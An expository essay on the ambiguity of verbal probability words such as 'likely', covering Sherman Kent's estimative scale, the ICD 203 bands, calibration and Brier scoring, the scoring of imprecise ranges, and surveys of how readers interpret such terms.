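# The ambiguity of verbal probability expressions and the scoring of calibration

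## Probability words, hedges and calibration

A verbal probability is a word or phrase that expresses how likely something is, such as "likely," "possible" or "almost certain." Intelligence analysts, scientists, lawyers and nearly everyone else who argues for a conclusion without being sure of it use such expressions. People attach different numbers to the same word, so a reader may take "likely" to mean a higher or lower probability than the writer meant. Anyone who later wants to know whether the writer was overconfident or underconfident has no number to check.

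In March 1951, US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that a Soviet-backed invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who sat on the Board of National Estimates that oversaw the draft, recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered that his own figure was about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was jolted, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board the same question. One had agreed to the wording with odds of about 20 to 80 in mind, another with 80 to 20, and the rest fell somewhere in between.

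The Board's disagreement troubled Kent more than the chairman's misreading. Its members had worked on the sentence together, in the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered whether for five months they had only seemed to agree on their judgments.

### Kent's odds table and its opponents

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, set out to standardize the vocabulary. They first tried to assign odds to eleven phrases, but gave up because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and no reader would infer them from the words. They then started from the numbers and kept only five grades between impossibility and certainty.

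| Kent's term | Odds | Margin | Implied range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

Kent left "possible" off this scale and reserved it for matters that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. He forbade putting any modifier before it. "Serious possibility" broke that rule, since "serious" implied odds without specifying them. Under the table, Kent's own estimate of 65 percent should have been written as "probable," and the 20 percent given by the colleague with the lowest estimate should have been written as "probably not."

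Kent's scheme has no term for a judgment of 15 percent, which falls between two of its ranges. Kent also listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not," which the table centers on 30 percent, but told readers in a note that the word meant about one chance in four.

Kent called the colleagues who resisted him "poets" and his own side "mathematicians." The poets held that writing about speculative matters can convey only a general sense, and one of them accused Kent of giving language a bogus precision. They wanted to keep "may well" and "distinctly possible" for cases where the evidence was too weak for "probably." Kent considered this fudging, because it let writers suggest odds without answering for them. He conceded that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that such readers will miss carefully graded meanings however hard the writer tries to convey them.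 The mathematicians also differed among themselves. Photo-interpreters had their own rigorous definitions, in which "possible" matched Kent's "probable" and "probable" matched his "almost certain."

A decade after the Yugoslavia estimate, President Kennedy misread a similar phrase in a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*, evaluated the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, and gave it "a fair chance of ultimate success." *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, reports that the Chiefs had agreed on a probability of about 30 percent. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to understand "fair chance" as "not too good," but Kennedy took it to mean favorable odds. The invasion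 failed, and Gray came to believe that his vague language had enabled the blunder.

This account comes from a 1979 book by Peter Wyden, and after a disaster people may remember their doubts as stronger than they were. The phrase was also conditional on significant local support for the landing force developing within two days, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, which adds that the Chiefs' information about that force was second- and third-hand. A reader who overlooked the condition would have overrated the plan even knowing the figure of 30 percent.

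### The current US standard

American intelligence analysts now work under an official translation table that gives each probability word a numerical range. The table appears in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2015. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of the table's two sets of terms.

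| First set | Second set | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly discourages mixing the two sets, and a product that mixes them must include a note that the paired terms mean the same thing. ODNI has since amended the text to make its analytic ombuds more independent and to require annual training in the standards, but the seven bands are still the ones it set in January 2015. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes ICD 203 under a notice that intelligence policies are under review.

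The ranges in ICD 203 close the gaps in Kent's table, although neighboring bands share an endpoint, so a judgment of exactly 20 percent fits two terms. They also change the probabilities that some words cover. Kent's article opens with a briefing officer who calls an airfield "almost certainly" military on evidence that goes 90 percent of the way to proving it. Under ICD 203, the officer would have to write "very likely" instead.

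It is uncertain how often analysts follow the table. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage used the framework, though this is one person's impression. The analyst proposed four bands instead of seven and complained that the standard makes analysts judge in steps of five points, but only the two outermost bands are that narrow; "likely" covers 25 points. Experiments have separately tested whether a table changes how readers interpret the words.

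### Likelihood and analytic confidence

ICD 203 distinguishes likelihood from analytic confidence, which people conflate in ordinary speech. Likelihood is the probability of the event. Analytic confidence is how sound the basis for that judgment is, given the logic behind it, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's grasp of the topic.

Friedman and colleagues illustrate the difference between likelihood and confidence with a coin. Most people would give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, with high confidence. They might also answer 50 percent for a visibly bent coin that nobody has tossed, but with low confidence, because they don't know which side the bend favors. If twenty tosses then produced fifteen heads, they would raise their estimate a good deal for the bent coin but not for the fair one. The two estimates start out the same but differ in how much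 further evidence ought to change them.

ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood, to keep the two separate. But they are not fully independent. A National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024 illustrates this with two invented judgments. It is plausible to judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia, but nonsensical to judge with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade, because near-certainty requires good evidence. Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, turns this connection into a working rule. The analyst starts from the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in comparable cases, and analytic confidence determines how far the particulars of the case may move the final probability away from it.

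In practice, probability and confidence are often hard to tell apart. Friedman and colleagues cite the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, which listed fourteen probability terms but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI stated "high confidence" that President Putin had aimed to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency stated "moderate confidence." A reader cannot tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less probable or only thought the evidence weaker.

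### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims given them prove true. If a forecaster gives 70 percent to each of ten claims and seven prove true, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only four prove true, the forecaster was overconfident. (Ten claims are too few to settle the matter in real life, where luck alone could produce either result.)

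Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate the claims that prove true from those that prove false. A forecaster can have one of these virtues without the other. Take ten claims, five of which turn out to be true, and three people who forecast all ten:

- Ann gives every claim 50 percent. Half come true, so her calibration is perfect, but her numbers do nothing to tell true claims from false ones.
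- Ben gives 80 percent to five claims, of which four come true, and 20 percent to the other five, of which one comes true. He is perfectly calibrated too, and he discriminates fairly well.
- Cora gives 60 percent to exactly the five claims that come true and 40 percent to the five that do not. Her discrimination is perfect. Her calibration is poor, because everything she rated at 60 percent happened and nothing she rated at 40 percent did.

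The Brier score puts both properties into one figure. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ the probability given to claim i, and oᵢ its outcome. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Ann misses by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. Ben misses by 0.2 on eight claims and by 0.8 on two, which gives (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Cora misses by 0.4 every time and also scores 0.16. Ben's errors come from imperfect discrimination and Cora's from probabilities that are too close to 0.5, but you can't tell that from the score alone.

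For a single forecast, the formula reduces to a squared error. Yugoslavia was not invaded in 1951, so if Kent had published his estimate of 65 percent, he would have scored 0.65², or about 0.42. That is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored with a forecast of 50 percent. One bad score does not show bad judgment, since events with a 35 percent chance happen often.

### Which hedges express a probability

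All three measures require a probability, but much cautious wording does not express one. A hedge is any wording that weakens a claim. Some hedges, such as "probably", express probability. Others express politeness, limit the scope of the claim, or indicate its source.

Of the reasons for hedging, politeness is the easiest to mistake for doubt. Kent noticed that analysts who found "it is likely" too blunt would write "we believe it likely," almost never intending to change the odds. But "we believe" alone was an accepted synonym for "probable" in the estimates, so a reader who counted both expressions would multiply 75 percent by 75 percent and get about 56 percent. Kent would have ruled that only "likely" expressed the odds in the combined phrase.

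A scope hedge changes which claim is scored. The Joint Chiefs' condition about local support was a scope hedge, as are phrases such as "in most provinces" or "before the end of the year." A scorer has to check whether the condition held before counting the forecast as right or wrong.

Source hedges include "reportedly" and, more loosely, "apparently" and "seems." Kent disliked them because they let the writer avoid saying who made a judgment and on what grounds. He observed that "reportedly" alone doesn't indicate how reliable a claim is, since an analyst's daily reports range from almost certain truth to almost certain nonsense. The meaning of some words also depends on context. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean that they possibly will, or only that they have the capability.

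### Intended, received and warranted probability

Once a scorer has separated the probability words from other hedges, each word may still correspond to three different numbers. The intended probability is the one the writer had in mind, the received probability is the one a reader takes the word to mean, and the warranted probability is the one the available evidence supports.

In 1951 Kent's intended probability was 65 percent, but the sentence was the whole Board's, and its members' intended probabilities ranged from 20 to 80 percent. The received probability at the Policy Planning Staff was well below Kent's. Nobody has established the warranted probability. The CIA's *Estimate of the Probability of an Invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951* restated the estimate's basic conclusion that the available intelligence did not show whether the Kremlin had decided to attack. Six weeks later the Intelligence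 Advisory Committee's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) reported no new evidence on the point.

Much of the effort to reform probability language has gone into closing the gap between the probability a writer intends and the one a reader understands. ICD 203 requires, as part of accuracy, that the customer receive the message the analyst meant to send. Even when writer and reader agree on a probability, the evidence may not support it. Kent and the chairman could have agreed on 65 percent and both misjudged the evidence.

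When a writer calls a conclusion "likely," a scorer can see the text and, in time, usually the outcome, but cannot directly observe the probability the writer intended, the one readers understood, or the one the evidence warranted. Kent learned the probabilities his colleagues intended only by asking them. A scorer can ask readers what probability they understood, but readers disagree widely in surveys of single words, so the answer depends on whom the scorer asks. To estimate the warranted probability, someone has to reassess the evidence, which repeats the writer's own task.

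## Why a word without a number has no single calibration score

A scorer who cannot observe what a writer meant by "likely" can still pick a number for the word and score that. Suppose a writer marks 100 claims "likely" and 65 of them prove true. If the scorer reads the word as a probability r, each true claim adds a squared error of (1 − r)² and each false one adds r². The average over all 100 claims is

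Brier score = 0.65 × (1 − r)² + 0.35 × r² = (r − 0.65)² + 0.2275

| Reading of "likely" | Brier score | Part due to miscalibration | How the writer looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.3500 | 0.1225 | Badly underconfident |
| 0.55 | 0.2375 | 0.0100 | Roughly right, slightly underconfident |
| 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0 | Perfectly calibrated |
| 0.80 | 0.2500 | 0.0225 | Overconfident |

Only the term (r − 0.65)² changes from row to row. It measures miscalibration, the distance between the reading and the share of claims that came true. The remaining 0.2275 is 0.65 × 0.35, which doesn't depend on the number the scorer picks. Forecasting researchers call this part refinement, and it measures how mixed the outcomes are among claims that received the same forecast. Good discrimination lowers it. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a theoretical paper on evaluating forecasters, treats calibration and refinement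 as separate parts of a score.

Two readings can even produce the same score when one makes the writer look overconfident and the other underconfident. Readings of 0.80 and 0.50 are equally far from 0.65, so both score 0.25, but the 0.50 reading is the one that makes the writer look underconfident.

Holding the writer to the ICD 203 band of 55–80 percent still leaves the scorer a choice, because three of the four readings in the table fall within it. With only 100 claims, a writer whose "likely" claims come true 55 percent of the time in the long run would have about a 3 percent chance of seeing 65 or more successes, if the claims are independent. A larger sample would reduce that uncertainty about the success rate, but the scorer would be just as free to choose a reading.

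### The cost of disagreement among readers

Instead of choosing one reading, a scorer could let many readers choose and average their errors. Call a reader's number R, the average reading μ, and the outcome o, which is 1 or 0. Any reader's error splits into two parts:

R − o = (R − μ) + (μ − o)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (R − μ)², (μ − o)² and a cross term, 2(R − μ)(μ − o). If the readings do not depend on the outcome, the cross term averages to zero, because readings above the mean cancel readings below it. That leaves

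Expected squared error = (μ − o)² + variance of R

If four readers each hold one of the readings in the table, their average reading is 0.575. A single reader who used that number would have a Brier score of 0.2331 on the 100 claims. The average of the four readers' Brier scores is higher, at 0.2663. The difference equals the variance of the four readings, 0.0331, to within rounding.

The extra 0.0331 does not depend on how well the writer judged the claims. It would remain even if the average reading matched the writer's intention exactly, and it is larger than the 0.0225 penalty for apparent overconfidence at a reading of 0.80.

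The derivation fails if readers know something about the subject. An informed reader might take "likely" to mean 80 percent when a claim looks sound and 55 percent when it looks shaky. Readings then tend to be higher for true claims, so the formula must also subtract twice the covariance between reading and outcome. This lowers the expected error, but a scorer who credits the improvement to the writer is partly scoring the reader's knowledge.

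### Pooling writers who use the word differently

Writers, like readers, disagree about what probability words mean. Suppose Dan and Eve each mark 100 claims "likely," but Dan means 60 percent and Eve means 90 percent. If 60 of Dan's claims and 90 of Eve's prove true, both are perfectly calibrated.

A scorer who doesn't know this reads every "likely" as 75 percent, so Dan looks overconfident by 15 points and Eve underconfident by 15. But if the scorer pools their claims, they look perfectly calibrated, because 150 of the 200 came true. The shared reading also hides how much Eve's claims differ from Dan's. Their average score is 0.165 on their own numbers and 0.1875 on the shared reading.

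Suppose Dan had meant 90 percent and Eve 60, with the same texts and the same outcomes. Each would be off by 30 points, and their average score, calculated from the numbers they meant, would rise to 0.255. Their pooled forecasts would still look perfectly calibrated when scored at 75 percent. A good pooled result can therefore come from two well-calibrated writers or two poorly calibrated ones.

A single document can have the same problem. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) point out that almost all high-level US intelligence estimates are written collectively. Anyone who scored the Board of National Estimates on its one sentence about Yugoslavia would already be pooling its members' different probabilities.

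### What the outcomes leave undetermined

For any one word, a record of outcomes gives only the share of claims that came true. The writer's miscalibration is the gap between that share and the probability the writer intended. If 65 percent of the claims called "likely" came true, the writer may be well calibrated and use the word to mean 65 percent, or may be overconfident and use it to mean 90 percent. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so collecting more outcomes cannot show whether the writer has an odd vocabulary or bad judgment.

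If a scorer defines a word as whatever share of claims came true, every record looks perfectly calibrated. With 65 of the 100 claims true, the scorer sets "likely" at 65 percent and the miscalibration term is zero. Had only 20 come true, the scorer would set "likely" at 20 percent and the term would still be zero. A translation that someone fits to a language model's outputs and their outcomes has the same defect.

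Such a translation can still be useful. If 65 of the writer's first 100 "likely" claims come true, and about 65 of the next 100 do too, readers can sensibly treat that writer's "likely" as 65 percent. They still won't know whether the writer knew how often those claims would come true.

To find out what probability the writer intended, the scorer needs evidence other than the outcomes. The writer can provide a table in advance that translates words into probabilities, or the scorer can ask what the writer meant, as Kent did.

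Outcomes do reveal something about discrimination when a writer uses several words. If a writer's "very likely" claims come true less often than the "likely" ones, something is wrong under any vocabulary that keeps the two in order. Refinement, too, is the same under every translation that gives different words different numbers. But even refinement can rank two writers differently depending on the scoring rule. Suppose each of two writers makes 100 claims:

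- Finn calls 50 claims "likely," of which 40 come true, and 50 "unlikely," of which 10 do.
- Gail calls 17 claims "certain," and all come true; 17 "impossible," and none do; and 66 "an even chance," of which 33 do.

If we set each word's probability to its observed frequency, Finn has a slightly better Brier score than Gail, 0.160 to 0.165, where lower is better. Gail has the better logarithmic score, 0.457 to Finn's 0.500. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Both rules are proper, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their true probabilities. *Proper Calibeating* makes the general point that refinement scores under different proper rules need not rise and fall together.

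Even when the scorer knows what every word means, random errors in word choice can make the same writer look overconfident or too cautious, depending on how the scorer groups the claims. Suppose the evidence supports 50 percent for 100 claims and 90 percent for another 100. A writer judges all of them correctly and uses "even chance" for 50 percent and "very likely" for 90 percent, but picks the wrong phrase one time in five. Of the 100 claims the writer calls "very likely," 80 have a 90 percent chance and 20 have a 50 percent chance, so about 82 come true and the writer looks overconfident. If the scorer instead groups the claims by what the evidence supported, the writer gave an average of 82 percent to those that deserved 90 percent, and so looks too cautious.

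*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) used random error of this kind to explain an apparent contradiction in psychology. Studies that analyzed judgments as a function of the objective probability generally found underconfidence, while calibration studies, which group judgments by the probability people state, commonly found overconfidence.

### One argument, one outcome

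Calibration is a property of a set of claims, but a reader often has only one argument with one conclusion. That conclusion turns out true or false, so the observed frequency is 100 or 0 percent, and no probability in between can match it. The result is also weak evidence about the writer. If one writer's "likely" conclusions come true 65 percent of the time and another's 80 percent, the first writer's are false only 1.75 times as often (35 percent versus 20 percent).

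Friedman and Zeckhauser describe how institutions ignore this. An analyst who generally does excellent work will still be criticized for getting a "big one" wrong, and without a systematic record nobody knows who deserves the benefit of the doubt. Members of Congress treated the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 as another intelligence failure, although the uprisings surprised most people, including leaders in the region. Some claims have no usable outcome. For example, a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program. Someone with enough information could have confirmed this claim about the past, but the available information was not enough to prove it.

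A critic who has no useful outcome to check a hedge against can ask whether the hedge fits the evidence. Checking that the writer followed good procedures isn't enough because, as Friedman and Zeckhauser note, analysts can use excellent methods and still produce inaccurate estimates. They object to ICD 203 listing accuracy among its standards of good method, because nobody can test whether good method leads to accuracy without defining the two separately.

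To judge whether a hedge is too strong or too weak, a critic has to estimate the probability the evidence supports and decide what probabilities the word covers. A critic who thinks the evidence supports 60 percent will accept "likely" if they read it as 55–80 percent, but will call it too strong if they read it as 80 percent. Two critics can therefore disagree about a hedge even when they agree about the evidence.

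The evidence may not support a single number. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, gives the example of an urn with 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 70 are red or blue in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a black ball is 30 percent, but the probability of drawing a blue one could be anywhere from 0 to 70 percent, and nothing in the description narrows that range.

Some philosophers think a rational person here may assign any probability between 0 and 70 percent. Others find such a choice arbitrary and hold that the person's degree of belief should be the whole range. Lyon assumes, without arguing for it, the principle behind the second view, that imprecise evidence calls for imprecise belief.

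The disagreement affects how a hedge is scored. If someone says the ball is "probably" blue and means 60 percent, the hedge is acceptable on the more lenient view but unjustified on the stricter one.

### How ambiguity compounds across premises

Most arguments rest on several hedged premises, and the ambiguity grows as a reader combines them. Suppose an argument needs three independent premises, and its author calls each one "likely" in the ICD 203 sense of 55–80 percent. The probability that all three are true is

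- at the lowest reading, 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17;
- at the highest reading, 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.51.

The highest reading is about one and a half times the lowest for one premise, and about three times the lowest for three premises together. In ICD 203's terms, the conjunction of the three could be anything from "very unlikely" to a "roughly even chance," but it is never "likely." It would reach 55 percent if each premise had a probability of about 82 percent, which is in the directive's "very likely" range. With five premises, the conjunction falls to between 5 and 33 percent.

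Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the premises are independent or the author means that each premise is likely given the ones before it. The probability that all the premises are true can be as high as 80 percent if they tend to be true or false together, and as low as zero if they tend to exclude one another. An author who writes "likely" three times has usually not said which case applies.

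In a valid argument, the probability that all the premises are true is also only a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, because the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of three premises and gives the conclusion a 17 percent chance has chosen the lowest reading of the word and ignored the other ways the conclusion could be true.

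### Scoring the word as a range

If "likely" means a range rather than a single number, a scorer can check whether the share of claims that come true falls inside it, but a useful score must also penalize wide ranges. For example, if the word means 55–80 percent and 65 of 100 "likely" claims come true, the writer passes. Without the penalty, writers could pass any such test by choosing vaguer words, and a forecast of "between 0 and 100 percent" could never fail.

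Interval forecasts can be scored when they are about quantities. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a US group called Delphi collected forecasts of case numbers, hospitalizations and deaths as intervals. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) describes the score the group used, which adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing the true figure. This works because a case count can fall inside an interval, whereas the outcome of a claim is either 1 or 0, and neither lies between 0.55 and 0.80. With the weights for an 80 percent interval, the range 0.55–0.80 would receive a penalty of 2.25 if the claim were true and 5.75 if it were false. The range 0–1 would receive a lower penalty of 1 in both cases, even though it gives no information about the claim.

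When forecasts are single numbers, the Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports r expects a score of (r − p)² + p(1 − p), by the same algebra as in the 100-claim example. This expected score is lowest only when r equals p. A rule with this property is called strictly proper.

In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no such rule exists for forecasts that consist of a lower and an upper probability, if the score must be a single real number that varies continuously with the forecast.

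Two simple rules for scoring a range show the difficulty. One averages the Brier scores of the two endpoints. For 55–80 percent, this gives 0.121 if the claim is true and 0.471 if it is false. The midpoint, 67.5 percent, scores better in both cases, at 0.106 and 0.456, so a forecaster who honestly holds the range should report a number instead. The gap of about 0.016 is the variance of the two endpoints, just as in the calculation for disagreeing readers. The other rule gives the range the best score of any point in it. Widening the range then never worsens the score, and "between 0 and 100 percent" always gets a perfect one.

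No rule in between works, for a geometric reason. Each forecast can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its penalty if the claim is true and its penalty if the claim is false. Under a continuous, strictly proper rule, the single-number forecasts form an unbroken curve. A range must lie above this curve, because if it lay on or below it, some forecaster who believes a single number would do at least as well by announcing the range. Some single number therefore has a lower penalty than the range whether the claim is true or false.

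In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that two of the philosopher Jim Joyce's positions are incompatible. Joyce held that degrees of belief are rational because of their closeness to the truth, and that sets of probabilities represent them better than single numbers do.

In response to their result, Seidenfeld and his co-authors proposed replacing the single score with a lexicographic rule, which compares forecasts on one criterion and uses another only to break ties. The rule is strictly proper for a probability range for one event, but it ranks forecasts without putting them on a common numerical scale.

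### What the later constructions assume

Konek keeps the single score and gives up strict propriety. He treats a forecast as a set of bets. If a ticket pays $1 when a claim is true, a forecaster with a range of 55–80 percent would buy it for 55 cents or less, sell it for 80 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. Once the outcome is known, the score adds up the forecaster's errors from accepting bets that lost money and from passing up bets that would have made money. A wider range leads to fewer losing bets but more missed winning ones.

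The scorer must first choose a penalty function that sets how much each kind of error counts. In a simplified version with tickets at every price from 0 to $1, weighting losing bets and missed bets equally reproduces the rule that averages the two ends, so the midpoint scores better than the range. If losing bets count twice as much as missed ones, the range scores better. Its penalty is 0.141 if the claim is true and 0.623 if it is false, compared with 0.158 and 0.683 for the midpoint. But under the same weights, someone who firmly believes 65 percent would minimize their expected penalty by announcing a range of 48–79 percent, so the width of the range reflects the scorer's weights, whatever the forecaster's evidence.

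For three possible outcomes, Konek shows how to build a penalty function around a given range so that no rival forecast is certain to beat that range. He calls the construction "lamentably baroque." His argument that it also rules out incoherent forecasts relies on two conjectures he does not prove.

He accepts that forecasters can still gain by misreporting, but argues this isn't always bad. A scorer might want to push an overcautious forecaster to announce a narrower, more informative range, while public health officials might want experts to announce wider ones. His position is reasonable for someone who collects forecasts to guide a decision, but it is less helpful to a scorer who wants to know what "likely" meant.

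Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that nobody can evaluate a range in isolation. They score the decision that it leads to, and they need three assumptions:

- A loss function specifies how bad each action is under each outcome.
- The person using the forecast chooses the action whose expected loss is smallest in the worst case the range allows.
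- The outcomes themselves come from a set of probabilities, like tosses of coins with different biases, and the scorer judges performance by the worst case in that set.

Suppose a person assigns a loss of 1 to carrying an umbrella and a loss of 4 to getting wet without one. If the forecast is a 20–30 percent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has a worst-case expected loss of 4 × 0.30 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so the person carries it. Forecasts of 30 percent and 5–95 percent lead to the same action, so all three forecasts get the same score.

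Fröhlich and Williamson prove that no constant forecast can beat the set of probabilities that generates the outcomes, but another may tie with it. For every loss function, some set ties with a single probability. They also prove that, for any rival forecast that really differs from the true set, the true set scores better under some loss function. A scorer would thus need to consider many possible decisions to tell ranges apart. Someone who publishes an essay calling its conclusion "likely" has no particular decision in mind, and its readers may face very different ones.

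They also distinguish scoring well from being calibrated. They call a forecast calibrated if a forecaster who insured people against losses from following it, at prices based on the forecast, would break even in the long run. The forecast with the best score is calibrated when forecasts are single probabilities, but it may not be when they are ranges.

Adding randomness to the scoring can restore strict propriety. In the scheme proposed in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025), a decision maker acts on the forecast and the forecaster shares in the result. The decision maker takes a weighted average of the probabilities in the range, but draws the weights at random after receiving the forecast. The forecaster knows only how probable each weighting is, so misreporting either end of the range leaves the forecaster worse off on some draws. The scheme works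 only if forecasters evaluate their own prospects with the same weights as the decision maker and every probability has a single best action. When the decision maker tells the forecaster nothing about the weighting, Singh and colleagues obtain a stronger form of the impossibility result, in which a rule that never gives forecasters a reason to misreport must give every forecast the same score.

Even a forecaster who states a single number can hold a range of probabilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, study what an ordinary strictly proper score can reveal about that range. If the forecaster lists every number that would be the best report under at least one probability in the set, the list recovers the set exactly. If the forecaster instead gives the single number with the best worst-case expected score, most of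 the information about the set is lost. Choosing this way under the Brier score, a forecaster who holds 55–80 percent would report 55 percent, the point in the range nearest to 50. Under another strictly proper rule in the paper, the same forecaster would report about 58 percent.

Lyon argues that even a range misdescribes degrees of belief if its bounds are exact, because degrees of belief, like clouds, have no sharp edges. He also distinguishes two reasons people hesitate to give a number. They may have a precise degree of belief that they can't express, or they may have no precise degree of belief. In the second case, there is no number behind "likely" for a scorer to find.

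*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) represents each phrase as a distribution that weights some probabilities more than others, rather than as a range with sharp bounds. For radiologists' reports, the distributions came from a survey of how radiologists interpret the phrases. The resulting measure depends on who was surveyed, and it penalizes the writer for the spread of a word's distribution. Wang and colleagues suggest, for example, that "maybe" could have a bell-like distribution centered on 50 percent. If a writer uses "maybe" for every claim and is right half the time, the paper's formula gives a calibration error of about 0.19. The error would be zero if "maybe" were fixed at exactly 50 percent.

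## Surveys of the numbers people attach to words

Researchers mostly find out what readers take a probability word to mean by asking them. They show each person a list of words, usually with no surrounding text, and for each one ask for a number from 0 to 100 percent, or for the lowest and highest numbers the word could cover. They report a central value for each word, such as the mean or median, and a spread, which measures how much people disagree. A scorer who wants a single number for "likely" needs the central value, and the spread indicates how many readers would have chosen a different number.

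### Wark's survey of analysts and policy officers

Kent and the poets had argued about whether probability words should have fixed meanings. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark measured how far intelligence professionals already agreed on those meanings. He collected questionnaires from 240 analysts at the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and from 63 officers on policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a probability from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, or marked it "Not Applicable" if no number fit. The policy officers received a shorter version.

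Wark counted an expression as having a consensus meaning if at least 70 percent of respondents answered within 10 points of the most common figure. Sixteen of the 41 expressions met this standard. Agreement was highest for "almost certainly," with 99 percent of analysts within 10 points of 90. For "likely," 83 percent were within 10 points of 70, and for "unlikely," 80 percent were within 10 points of 20. "Possibly" did not meet the standard, because only 53 percent of analysts were within 10 points of the most common answer, 50.

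"Serious possibility," the phrase that had divided Kent's Board, also failed. The analysts' answers had two peaks, and fewer than half were within 10 points of the most common answer. Policy officers' most common answer for "highly likely" was 80, lower than the analysts' 90, but for "serious possibility" it was 70, higher than the analysts' 60. Wark nevertheless wrote that policy officers consistently gave lower figures than analysts, a claim that fits the chairman's low reading in 1951.

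Wark's test for consensus is lenient. For a writer and a reader chosen at random from the analysts he surveyed, the chance that both place "likely" between 60 and 80 percent is 0.83 × 0.83, or about 69 percent. In the other 31 percent of pairs, at least one person gives a number outside that range, and two people within it can still differ by up to 20 points.

Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every probability expression, though Wark suspected that many who disapproved of the exercise had not sent the form back.

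### Averages across studies

Later researchers used the same design with other groups. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, had 188 people put numbers on 41 phrases. The answers were reasonably consistent, but opposites did not mirror each other. Respondents put "quite likely" at 79 percent and "quite unlikely" at 11 percent, rather than the 21 percent that symmetry would give. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that positive words such as "likely" generally lie closer to 50 percent than their negatives do. A scorer who sets "unlikely" at 100 minus the number for "likely" will therefore tend to set it too high.

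Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, tabulated averages for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions the averages varied only modestly, despite differences in the people, the instructions and the form of the question. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people.

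They also found that adding "very" halves the distance between a word and the nearer end of the scale, so if "likely" is 70 percent, "very likely" should be about 85. A negative prefix presumably halves the distance too, but the result is measured from the opposite end. "Quite likely" at 79 percent is 21 points short of certainty, so "quite unlikely" would be about 10.5 percent, close to Lichtenstein and Newman's 11.

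Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 in a meta-analysis, which pools results statistically. The samples ranged from 11 to 683 people, with a median of 70, and about half of them consisted mainly of students. Vogel and colleagues kept the 35 expressions for which they had at least four sets of results. The pooled means ran from 7 percent for "impossible" to 95 percent for "definite," with the others spread fairly evenly between. (The mean for "impossible" is above zero partly because no answer can fall below zero to offset the loose or careless ones.)

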